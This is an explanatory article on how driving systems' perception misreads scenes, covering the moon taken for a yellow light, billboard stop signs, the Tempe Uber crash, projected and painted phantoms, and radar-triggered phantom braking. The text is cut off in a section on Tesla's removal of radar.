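# Perceptual misreadings by driving systems: false traffic lights, phantom braking and unstable object labels

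## How a driving system turns sensor readings into objects

Cars that steer and brake by themselves rely on perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. That description is sometimes wrong. An owner's video shows a Tesla displaying the moon as a yellow traffic light. Other Tesla owners have reported sudden braking on empty, sunlit highways. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, changed its label several times for a woman pushing a bicycle before it struck and killed her. Perception errors are suspected in all three cases, although no official finding has established what caused the sudden braking.

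The Teslas and the Uber car belonged to different legal categories, based on the levels of automation in SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting rule from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same levels. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the car may steer and brake but a human must stay engaged in the driving the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are in this category. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which can perform the entire driving task, even if only within set conditions. Uber was testing one of these in Tempe, since NHTSA's definition includes prototypes, with or without a safety operator aboard.

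### One cyclist, three sensors

Suppose a cyclist is riding along the edge of a road at dusk, eighty metres ahead of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar.

The camera records colour and fine texture, and is the only one of the three sensors that can tell a red light from a green one. A single-lens camera produces a flat image with no record of distance, so software has to estimate depth from learned visual patterns, as Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues explain in their survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). A small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same patch of pixels. Darkness and glare also degrade the image, so at dusk the cyclist may appear as a few dozen dim pixels against a dim verge.

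Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points with accurate positions in three dimensions, by day or night. It does not record colour or measure speed directly, as *Refining Roadside 4D Radar Vehicle Classification Using Point-Cloud Dispersion* (2026) notes of speed, so the software must work out an object's speed by comparing successive scans. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues rate lidar as poor in rain and fog in their comparison table but call it reliable in those conditions in their text. The table is probably right, since Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list fog and rain among the causes of a weakened and scattered laser signal.

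Radar does the same with radio waves, and the shift in frequency of the echo gives speed directly. It works in the dark and copes better with rain and fog than the other two. However, it measures only the part of an object's speed that lies along the line of sight, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, so a cyclist crossing the road at right angles gives nearly the same speed reading as a stationary one. Echoes are sparse, and some bounce off a second surface before reaching the antenna, which can produce false, missing or unstable returns. Metal reflects strongly and pedestrians weakly, and *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists false detections on metallic objects among radar's main drawbacks. Traditional automotive radar also has no height resolution, according to *RadarXFormer* (2026), so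 it cannot by itself distinguish a sign above the road from an object standing on the road. Radar is also bad at identifying shapes. The roadside radar in *Refining Roadside 4D Radar Vehicle Classification Using Point-Cloud Dispersion* often confused passenger cars with motorcycles.

Because these weaknesses only partly overlap, many designers combine the sensors. The *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one such design in detail. Uber's car had one roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres, and ten cameras, though the close-range cameras were not in use at the time of the crash. Tesla instead moved from radar plus cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). That document is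 the closing summary of an inquiry into phantom braking, which is sudden slowing by an engaged system with no obstacle or other reason visible to the driver.

### How a network learns to put names to things

A driving system uses a neural network to sort pixels and laser points into objects. The network is a long series of calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To prepare its training data, annotators draw a box around each car, pedestrian, bicycle and traffic light in recorded images and label it. The network then produces its own boxes and labels for the same images. A formula measures how far these are from the annotators' answers, and a procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights and install the network in a car.

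The network learns whatever patterns separated bicycles from everything else in the training pictures, without learning what a bicycle is for. It can only assign labels that the developers defined. Uber's system had four: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for an unknown object. Training examples are also scarce for some situations. Annotation is slow manual work, and Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues observe that real driving data rarely captures critical events such as pedestrians crossing in poor light. A cyclist is therefore harder to recognize at dusk than at noon, both because the image is worse and because the training data contains fewer similar examples.

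### Scores and thresholds

For each object it proposes, the network outputs a box (detection), a category (classification) and a confidence score, such as "bicycle, 0.62". This score does not necessarily mean there is a 62 per cent chance that the object is a bicycle. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), a paper from a neighbouring field with the same problem, cites Guo and colleagues' finding that modern networks' scores often fail to match their actual accuracy.

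To decide which detections the system should act on, its designers set a confidence threshold, commonly 0.3 or 0.5 in published evaluations, and discard every detection that scores below it. A remaining detection that matches no real object is a false positive. A false negative is a real object that the system either doesn't detect or detects with a score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and it can add many for each real object recovered.

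Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the trade-off between missed objects and false positives in an off-the-shelf camera detector, without changing its weights. A threshold tuned on clear days missed between 28 and 36 per cent of objects at night. To bring the misses back down to 20 per cent, they had to lower the threshold so far that the detector produced between 43 and 117 false positives per image. On a separate set of photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, meeting the same 20 per cent target produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image. These figures are for a general-purpose detector working on single images. A carmaker's own network should do better, but it is subject to the same trade-off.

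Where should the line go? Taylor and colleagues propose a rule that makes the value judgement explicit. Let λ be the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one missed object, and let p be the probability that a given detection is real. Discarding the detection costs λp on average, and keeping it costs 1 − p. Keeping it is the better bet when λp is at least 1 − p, which rearranges to

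p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

A designer who considers a false alarm and a miss equally bad keeps detections whose probability of being correct, p, is at least 0.5. If the designer would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss, the threshold drops to 0.1. The rule works only if p is an actual probability, so the proposal uses a second model to estimate p instead of using the raw score directly.

False positives are also easier to notice than misses. A false positive appears on the screen or makes the car brake. An object the network never detected has no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, and Taylor and colleagues note that a miss leaves no trace while the system is running. Collections of strange errors made by cars will therefore contain too few misses relative to false positives.

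### From a box to the brakes

A single image doesn't show where the cyclist is going, so the system keeps a track, a record that links detections of one object over time and stores its past positions and estimated speed. *Foundation4D* (2026) uses a typical tracking procedure. A filter predicts the cyclist's current position from his last position and velocity. The software then pairs new detections with predicted positions, choosing the pairs that lie closest together and rejecting any that are too far apart. A matched detection updates its track, an unmatched detection starts a new one, and a track without a match stays open for a limited time in case the object reappears. *Foundation4D* applies this procedure to recorded clips, so it can then smooth the tracks using later observations, which a moving car does not yet have.

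Tracking can also keep false positives from triggering the brakes. Designers can require several matches in a row before the car reacts, which screens out a detection that appears only once. This also delays the response to real objects, and at highway speed a car travels about thirty metres in a second.

Next comes path prediction, the estimate of where the tracked object will go. In Uber's system, the NTSB found, this depended on the label as well as the track. The software assigned most classified objects a goal: a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would carry on along that lane. It then generated possible trajectories from the goal and the object's earlier positions. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the system changed its planned motion or braked. So a wrong label early in the chain can turn into a wrong forecast further down, even when the object's position is perfectly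 accurate. (Some newer designs replace most of this chain with a single end-to-end network, which goes from sensor data to a driving path or command.)

### What counts as a misreading

A driving system misreads a scene when it mistakes one thing for another, detects an obstacle that is not there, or keeps changing the category it assigns to an object. A system that shows the moon as a traffic light has assigned the wrong category. Braking on an empty road would be an example of detecting an absent obstacle, but only if perception triggered the brakes. In Tempe, the system kept changing the category it assigned.

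Missing an object is a different error from misreading it. If the cyclist's score never clears the threshold, the system has no entry for him, so there is no wrong entry to correct.

A car can also do the wrong thing when its perception gets the essentials right, and that is not a misreading. The Tempe crash includes an example. According to the NTSB, 1.2 seconds before impact Uber's system had identified a bicycle directly in the car's path and registered an emergency, but it then suppressed braking for one second. This delay was part of planning rather than perception, although Uber had added it because it worried that false alarms from misreadings would trigger violent manoeuvres.

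Software faults are the hardest to distinguish from misreadings, because the two can look identical to the driver. If the clocks of two sensors drift apart, the system may place one car in two positions, and the extra car looks like an invented obstacle even though the recogniser worked correctly. Safety engineers have separate standards for the two problems. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. They assign interference from weather and surroundings to ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but are still not good enough. Most misreadings belong under the second standard. Engineers can repair a fault, whereas a misreading usually calls for different training data, sensors or design. In Tempe the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, which is evidence against a fault but does not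 exclude one that the system could not detect.

### How far to trust the evidence

Investigators' records are the strongest evidence. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB published a timeline of what the system detected, how it labelled it and what path it predicted, in steps as short as a tenth of a second. The record is not fully independent, because Uber supplied the data and the chief of staff of its self-driving unit was in the investigating group. But the investigators also examined a playback of the sensor output themselves, and the result was unflattering to Uber.

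Regulators' complaint files can show that many owners met the same behaviour in production cars, but they seldom show why it happened. Their counts can also be unreliable. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened the phantom-braking inquiry, listed 354 complaints, while the closing summary gives 314 for the same day. NHTSA also observed that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage, so a peak may partly reflect publicity. NHTSA acknowledges that in its separate crash data, companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse.

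Controlled experiments are the best evidence of how an error can arise, because researchers can vary the light or the threshold while keeping everything else the same, which crash investigators cannot do. They rank only third as evidence of what happened on a road. Most use public detectors, and a mechanism that causes errors in one of those may not operate in a Tesla.

An owner's video can establish that a car's display showed a traffic light where the moon was. It contains no confidence scores or sensor logs, and viewers often can't tell which software version was running or whether the car would have braked if the driver hadn't intervened. People outside the company can explain such a case only by inferring from how networks of this type generally behave.

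## The moon taken for a traffic light and pictures taken for signs

### What the owners filmed

On 23 July 2021, a Tesla owner named Jordan Nelson posted a video filmed on a highway at dusk, with a yellowish moon low in the sky ahead. The car's screen shows a yellow traffic light, though that stretch of road has none. The light seems to approach and pass, and then another appears. The Indian newspaper Udayavani counted thirteen lights in its report *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021).

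Nelson complained to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the car "wanted to keep slowing down", in a tweet reproduced in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*. Another user asked whether he could feel it, and he described a slight hesitation when the light came up rather than firm braking, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*. The speed on the screen also does not appear to change, so the video is good evidence of what the display showed but weak evidence that the moon slowed the car much. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) mentions a second owner who replied with a video of the same thing, which makes a defect in Nelson's car a less likely explanation.

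Three months earlier, on 14 April, Andy Weedman had posted that his Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he noticed a billboard reminding drivers to stop for school buses, with a picture of a stop sign beside a gigantic policeman, as Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps "Slamming on the Brakes" When It Sees Stop Sign* reports that Weedman then filmed the car, with Autopilot on, going from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road. This case is stronger than Nelson's because the car visibly stopped and reacted in the same place on several drives, which makes a stray reflection or a momentary glitch an unlikely cause.

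An older case dates from spring 2020, soon after Tesla released a test version of Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, an opt-in feature that makes the car respond to signals. An owner's video shows his car slowing for a Burger King sign on a 40 mph road, then continuing. These signs are round, as HotHardware's *Burger King Hilariously Capitalizes On Tesla's Autopilot Confusing Restaurant Logo* points out, while a stop sign has eight sides. Burger King used the video in an advertisement and offered owners a free Whopper for one day in June. The advertisement is weaker evidence than the original clip, because Gizmodo Australia noticed that someone seemed to have altered the car's map display. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) also treated the campaign's claims with caution. Business Insider reports that Tesla fixed the error in a later update.

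The remaining cases are less well documented. Business Insider mentions owners whose cars mistook the sun for a red light, and a clip of a Tesla confused by a truck carrying traffic lights. *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (Interesting Engineering, 2020) describes another clip, in which a Model 3 mistook the lettering on a petrol station's flag for red lights.

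All of these cases rest on owners' videos or accounts, without public logs from the cars. Formal-looking records add little to this evidence. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, bases its entry *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* on Nelson's tweet and two press articles, and dates the incident to both 22 and 23 July.

### Signs and signals in newer software

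Reports of Tesla's 2025 and 2026 software misreading the moon, the sun or a billboard are hard to find. Tesla may have fixed these errors, or owners may no longer think them worth filming. The sign and signal problems publicly reported in those years were different.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stay stopped at a red light, stop fully, or detect and display the correct signal. It also lists six crashes in which a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. Most of these errors are the opposite of Nelson's, since the light was real and the car failed to obey it. Perception may not be at fault in all of them. At least some of the cars that crashed appeared to stop completely before driving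 on, which suggests that the system had detected the red light and went wrong later. NHTSA has asked Tesla for information on the whole system, including Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, so better evidence on this feature may become available.

A Belgian road-safety group, Johanna.be, tested Full Self-Driving in zones with a limit of 30 km/h. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car displayed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of them. It also reports that the car drove through at 50 km/h moments after correctly identifying a 30 sign. If so, the camera and classifier worked and something replaced their output, so the headline *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) may be wrong to call this misreading. The replacement could have been a speed limit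 stored in a map or a default for built-up areas, but both explanations are inferences from outside the company.

### High confidence in a wrong answer

The moon and a yellow signal are both small, round, bright and yellow, so a network unsurprisingly gives them similar scores. That resemblance alone doesn't explain why the score for "yellow light" would be high enough to put a light on the screen thirteen times in a row.

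Part of the answer may lie in the arithmetic behind the confidence score. A closed-set classifier must choose among the categories it was trained on. Its last layer computes a raw score f for each category, and the softmax formula converts these raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For category k out of K categories,

p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_K)]

A toy classifier can label an image as a red light, a yellow light or a green light. If an image of the moon gets raw scores of 1, 5 and 0 for those labels, the exponentials of the scores are 2.7, 148.4 and 1.0, which add up to 152.1. The confidence in "yellow light" is therefore 148.4/152.1, or about 98 per cent.

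Now suppose the moon doesn't look much like a red, yellow or green light, and the raw scores are −9, −5 and −10. The confidence in "yellow light" is still 98 per cent, because softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, and those haven't changed. The 98 per cent therefore means only that yellow fits much better than red or green, not that the image looks much like a traffic light.

Raising the threshold does little to prevent errors like this one. If 0.98 were a true probability, discarding the detection would make sense only if one false alarm were worse than 49 missed lights. A threshold high enough to discard it would also discard many real signals.

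Unlike the toy example, practical detectors can usually reject an image region as background, and they do so for most regions of most images. However, they learn what background looks like from examples, which rarely include a low yellow moon straight above the road. Tesla has not published the scores from Nelson's drive, so this explanation of the moon error is an inference.

*MobilBye* (2019) reports a test of another commercial product, the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that reads speed limits for the driver. The researchers showed it images of signs with 21 numbers, nearly all of which no road uses as a speed limit. The unit ignored 15. It read 69 as 60, 71 as 70 and 88 as 80, and it read both 180 and 190 as 110. One would expect these results from a classifier with a category for each real limit and an imperfect way to reject everything else, although Mobileye's design is not public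 either.

### Far from the training data

The toy example used scores chosen to make the point. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind, must produce such scores for some inputs. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula.

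The proof multiplies an input by an ever larger number α. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves, and every raw score then changes linearly with α. Unless two categories have exactly the same slope, which is very unlikely in a trained network, the gap between the score with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, and softmax gives that category a confidence that approaches 1. In the toy example, doubling the scores 1, 5 and 0 raises the confidence in yellow from 98 to 99.96 per cent.

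Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image cannot be scaled up without limit. They therefore also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles, and tested it on images from outside those categories. Its average confidence was 95 per cent on new photographs from the ten categories, 80 per cent on house numbers and 83 per cent on blurred random noise. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95 per cent of the photographs from the ten categories also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

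A change in training partly fixed the problem. Half the images in each training batch were noise, and the procedure penalised the network for confidently assigning them to any category. It also searched near each noise image for the variation that produced the most confidence, and penalised that confidence too. The share of house numbers, which look nothing like the training images, that passed the threshold dropped from 78 to 12 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But the share hardly moved for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in other categories that somewhat resemble the training images, falling only from 71.5 to 71.1 per cent.

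This matters for the moon, which looks quite like a yellow signal. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reviews the method among other ways to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It notes that the simpler version, which does not search for the worst variation, needs a great many noise samples to cover everything outside the training data. The system still compares a confidence score with a threshold, so it will accept a look-alike that scores as high as the real object.

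Better recognition of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have helped with Weedman's billboard, because a picture of a stop sign looks like a stop sign, and the training data contains many stop signs.

### What the moon does when the car moves

Motion is a more promising way to tell the moon from a traffic light. The moon is about 3,470 kilometres across and 384,000 kilometres away, so it spans about 0.52 degrees of the view. The lens of a standard large traffic signal is 30 centimetres across and spans the same angle from 33 metres away, so both can fill the same round patch of pixels in a single frame.

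Then the car drives ten metres, which takes about a third of a second at highway speed. The lens is now 23 metres away and spans 0.75 degrees, while the moon still spans 0.52 degrees. In a camera that spreads 50 degrees of view across 1,280 pixels, the lens would have grown from 13 pixels to 19, and the moon would have stayed at 13.

The growth also gives the distance. For small angles, apparent width is real width divided by distance, so if the car covers a distance s towards an object at distance D, the object's apparent width grows by a factor

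r = D / (D − s), which rearranges to D = s × r / (r − 1)

For the lens, r is 33/23, or about 1.43, so the formula gives a distance of 33 metres. For the moon, r is 1, which makes the denominator zero, so no finite distance fits.

The further away a traffic light is, the harder it is to measure how much its lens grows in the image as the car approaches. A lens 100 metres away would cover little more than four pixels and gain only half a pixel in ten metres of driving. But this difficulty does not justify mistaking the moon for a standard lens, because the system would have to place it at about 33 metres, where a real lens's growth is easy to see.

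Height in the image is an even stronger cue. A lens four metres above the camera sits 6.9 degrees above the horizontal at 33 metres and 9.9 degrees at 23 metres, a shift of about 75 pixels in the same camera. Even at 100 metres, the lens would climb six or seven pixels over the next ten metres, while the moon would stay at the same height. Bumps and hills tilt the camera and move everything in the image, so the software has to compare the suspected light with the background, but driving systems need to track the car's own movement for other reasons anyway.

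The sun spans almost the same angle as the moon, and driving ten metres changes its appearance just as little, so the same test would also rule it out as a red light.

The video suggests that Tesla's system did not use these cues, or gave them too little weight. Each of the thirteen lights seemed to come closer and pass, as a real signal 30 or 40 metres ahead would. The system may have estimated a distance from the moon's apparent size at a single moment, placed a light there, removed it when the car reached that spot, and then detected the moon again. All of this is inference, and the display may simplify what the driving software computes. A network can also receive several frames without having learned to use the differences between them. Tracking the object over time and recognising it as the same yellow disc throughout would also have helped.

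### What a picture of a sign has and lacks

The picture on Weedman's billboard had the eight sides, red colour, white border and four letters of a real stop sign, which are nearly all the features a classifier uses. The Burger King sign looked less like a stop sign, and the petrol station's flag had little in common with one beyond red marks in roughly the right part of the view. If those two videos show what they seem to, the 2020 system relied heavily on colour. Colour would then be a shortcut, a feature that usually leads to the right answer but isn't what makes it right.

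A picture lacks some properties of a real sign, starting with size. Weedman's was large. Its exact width is unknown, but suppose it was 1.5 metres across, twice the width of a common American stop sign. From 40 metres, it would look exactly like a real sign at 20 metres. After the car drove ten metres closer, the picture would look a third larger, whereas the real sign would look twice as large. The growth formula would put the picture's starting distance at 40 metres, and multiplying that by the angle it spanned at the start would give a width of 1.5 metres. The measurement used to reject the moon would therefore also show that this sign is the wrong size.

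Size alone cannot distinguish a picture of a stop sign from a real one, because real signs come in several sizes and an advertiser could print one at the normal scale. But the picture has no post of its own and shares a flat surface with a policeman and some advertising text. It is also usually not at a junction, and Weedman's car stopped in the middle of the road, where it had nothing to give way to.

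These properties are hard to build in as rules because real stop signs often lack them. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes a 2020 talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, listed some of the forms stop signs take. Construction workers wave them, school buses carry them, and some share a post with other signs. A rule that required a post and a junction would reject a sign held up by a worker in the middle of a block, where ignoring it could kill someone.

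*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* also describes how Tesla dealt with signs half hidden by leaves. Engineers noticed that the boxes around such signs flickered. They trained a rough detector for hidden signs, sent it to customers' cars, and got back tens of thousands of similar images to train on. This method is good at finding more examples of a known problem, and Tesla may well have fixed the Burger King error in a similar way, though that is a guess. But every example of a leafy, tilted or hand-held stop sign also trains the network to put less weight on a sign's location and surroundings, which are the clues that would show that a billboard is not a stop sign.

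Jalopnik pointed out that a system trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might make the opposite mistake and ignore a real sign standing in front of a billboard. The two scenes can look the same from one camera position, but they look different a few metres further on, because the real sign grows faster in the image than the billboard behind it and moves across it.

### Projected signs and a painted wall

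In 2020, Nassi and colleagues briefly projected flat images of things like pedestrians and road signs onto real surroundings, and driver-assistance systems treated them as real objects. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper about fooling face recognition, summarises the study and attributes the weakness to the loss of depth information in sensing. An earlier demonstration in *MobilBye* caused the Mobileye unit to report a speed limit of 90 km/h on a city road where the limit was 30.

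Researchers call such images phantoms. *bAdvertisement* (2022) defines a phantom as a two-dimensional representation of an object used to deceive a driver-assistance system, and extends the idea to printed advertisements. Weedman's billboard fits this definition except for the intent, since its designer wanted human drivers to stop for school buses.

As a defence, Nassi and colleagues proposed checking a detected object's light, context, surface and depth. A projected sign gives off light, whereas a real one reflects it. The projection may also appear where no sign would be, and the bricks or leaves behind it show through. It has no depth apart from that of the surface it falls on.

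Some of these checks would fail on the owners' cases. A check of light should find nothing wrong with a sign pictured on a billboard, because ink reflects daylight just as paint on a real sign does, and a smooth printed board has much the same surface as a smooth metal sign. Context and depth are more useful, since the picture is part of a larger flat panel, while a real sign normally stands clear of its background. Only context would help with the truck carrying traffic lights, because its cargo was real signals with the right size, shape and surface.

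In March 2025 the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober used a picture to hide an obstacle rather than to add a false sign. He painted a wall to look like the road beyond it, and a Tesla Model Y mistook the painting for the road and drove through the wall. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes problems with the test. Rober had used basic Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving, critics objected to his multiple takes, and the lidar-equipped car in the video came from Luminar, which sells lidar.

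Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test on a closed course with Full Self-Driving on. A 2022 Model Y with Tesla's older computer and cameras, known as Hardware 3, failed every time, and Paul had to brake. The car registered nothing until he crept forward. Futurism quotes him as saying that it first showed its own shadow on the wall and then, when it was almost touching, the wall itself. Even then, the cameras may not have been responsible, since Carscoops reports Rober's suggestion that the ultrasonic parking sensors could have been.

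A Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and version 13.2.8 of the software did much better. It displayed the wall from a distance and stopped by itself in every run. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement, because the Cybertruck had sharper cameras, a faster computer, newer software and a different body. MotorBiscuit adds that the Cybertruck's runs took place in the evening, and a painted sky that matches the real one at noon may stand out at dusk.

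*Ghost Attack* claims that sensors with higher resolution are more susceptible to high-quality deceptions unless they have proper defences. The results also seem to conflict with this claim, since only the car with the sharper cameras stopped. Better cameras may make it easier to see the seams and brushwork of a crude fake but harder to reject a very good one. A test with two cars and one wall is too small to show whether this is true.

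In principle, a car could use its own motion to tell that the wall is a picture, just as it could to tell that the moon is not a traffic light. If the wall is 33 metres away and the car drives ten metres towards it, everything painted on it, including the distant hills, appears 43 per cent larger. Real hills a kilometre away would appear only 1 per cent larger. Lidar measures the distance to the wall directly, so this comparison is unnecessary.

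### Storing signal positions in a map

Neither lidar nor radar can tell whether a traffic light is red. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011) starts from this limitation and describes a method developed at Google, which was to record the location of every traffic light in advance.

The procedure first builds a map, using camera images to work out the three-dimensional position of each light and recording which lane it controls. Later, a car on the same road estimates its own position, looks up the lights ahead and calculates where each one should appear in the camera's view. It then checks those places to find out whether each light is red, yellow or green.

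This leaves less room for error, because a search window of 100 by 100 pixels covers less than 1 per cent of a 1,280 by 960 pixel image. The moon could still cause trouble if it shone directly behind a mapped signal, but the system could not mistake it for a signal on a highway where none is mapped. A system that strictly followed its map would also ignore the truck's cargo, the restaurant sign and the flag. With a map of stop signs, it would ignore the billboard too.

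This approach requires precise positioning. If the car's estimate of its own position is off by one metre to the side, a light 50 metres ahead appears about 29 pixels from where the car expects it, so the search windows can't be too small. *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation* (Barnes, Maddern and Posner, 2015) describes the choice designers faced between using exact positions, which requires accurate and expensive mapping, and searching the whole image, which increases the chance of false detections.

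Maps also go out of date. When a city moves a signal to a new pole, a system that checks only the old position will miss it. It will also miss temporary signals at roadworks, which no map contains. In both cases, a strict map filter replaces a harmless error, hesitating at the moon, with a dangerous one, running a real red light.

*aUToLights* (2023), from the University of Toronto, describes a system that starts with camera detections and uses them to correct the map where it has missing or extra lights. The team's earlier system started from the map. The newer one estimates the three-dimensional position of an unmapped light from prior knowledge of a traffic light's size. This works well for a real signal, but the same calculation would place the moon about 33 metres ahead. To reject the moon, the system would also need to check that the light stays in one place on the map, since the moon's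 calculated position would keep moving forward with the car.

Barnes and colleagues treat the map as a source of probabilities instead of a strict filter. A simplified example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a detection is 50 times as likely when a real light is present as when there isn't one. At a mapped position, where the chance of a light was already 90 per cent, the detection raises it to 99.8 per cent. On a highway with no mapped signals, where the chance was perhaps 1 in 10,000, the same detection raises it only to about 0.5 per cent. At roadworks with warning signs, it raises a starting chance of 1 in 20 to 72 per cent.

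A designer who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss would set the system to act on any detection with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a real traffic light. The system would then obey the temporary signal at the roadworks and ignore the moon over the highway. It would also ignore a real temporary signal on that highway if nobody had put up a warning sign.

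## Braking for shadows, overpasses and empty road

Phantom braking has drawn far more complaints than false traffic lights or pictures of stop signs. Radar can cause it when the echo from a bridge resembles the echo from a stopped car. It can also happen with cameras, when the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle or misjudges how far away something is. Tesla, which has used both kinds of system, removed radar from its cars in 2021, partly because of false braking at bridges. Complaints about phantom braking then rose.

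### Echoes from bridges and signs

When a car with a radar in its bumper travels towards a bridge at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the radar detects an object getting closer at 30 metres per second. A lorry parked in the lane, a road sign or a crash barrier would get closer at the same speed. Speed can therefore be used to tell moving traffic from stationary objects, but not to tell the parked lorry from the bridge.

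Height could distinguish a bridge from an obstacle on the road, but traditional automotive radar does not resolve it. Even a radar that measured vertical angles would have trouble on a road that isn't flat. If the underside of the bridge is 5 metres above the road and the radar is half a metre above it, the bridge is 4.5 metres higher than the radar, an angle of only 1.7 degrees from 150 metres away. If the road also drops by 3 per cent on the way to the bridge, it falls by the same 4.5 metres, and the underside of the bridge is level with the radar, directly ahead.

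Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a company blog post, describes the problem of determining whether a car will pass under a bridge over a dip or a sign on a rise. Satellite positioning and navigation data did not give height accurately enough to show this. By the time the slope changed and the answer became clear, it would be too late to brake.

Discarding every stationary echo would prevent these false alarms, but the radar would then also miss a stopped lorry. Something like this may have happened in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. flyingpenguin's *Tesla Learning is Oxymoronic* quotes a press report with two theories from engineers. Either the cameras and the radar both failed to detect the lorry, or the cameras missed it and the computer rejected the radar echo as false, perhaps as coming from an overpass or a sign.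 Andrew Kouri, a former Autopilot engineer quoted on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, believed that the car had misidentified the underside of the lorry as a bridge. Both accounts are opinions rather than official findings.

In its post that September, Tesla said it planned to let radar trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera. Radar had been a supplement to the camera since October 2014. The change made false alarms a more serious problem, because the strength of a radar echo is a poor guide to danger. A discarded drinks can may look like a large obstacle if its hollow end faces the car, while wood and painted plastic are nearly transparent to radar.

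Tesla's new software extracted six times as many objects from the same radar. It also checked snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart against the car's speed and expected path, which helps reject stray reflections. This check doesn't remove bridges, because they are real objects that return a steady echo.

To reduce false braking for bridges and signs, Tesla used data from its customers' cars. Each car would note the positions of stationary radar objects and silently record when it would have braked, and Tesla would compare this with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a whitelist for that location. The system would not begin braking on radar alone until "the data shows that false braking events would be rare," Tesla said (quoted in Fortune, 2016).

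The whitelist has much the same weaknesses as a map of traffic signals. A new sign can cause false braking until enough cars have driven past it. A lorry that breaks down under a listed bridge is more dangerous, because its echo comes from nearly the same place as the bridge's. Tesla's post does not explain how the software would tell the two echoes apart.

Tesla also planned for its cars to brake gently at first, and to reach full force only when the system was about 99.99 per cent certain of a collision. Under Taylor and colleagues' proposed rule for setting thresholds, that figure suits a designer who would accept roughly 10,000 missed obstacles to avoid one false emergency stop. The high threshold was less dangerous than this ratio suggests, because the camera or the driver could still react if the radar didn't trigger full braking, and gentle braking would already have begun.

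### Tesla's case for removing the radar

In June 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a workshop on autonomous driving that the company had started shipping cars without radar three weeks earlier. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop* reports him saying that vision had become about a hundred times better than radar, so radar was now mostly adding noise. He also showed a tweet in which Musk asked which sensor to believe when vision and radar disagree.

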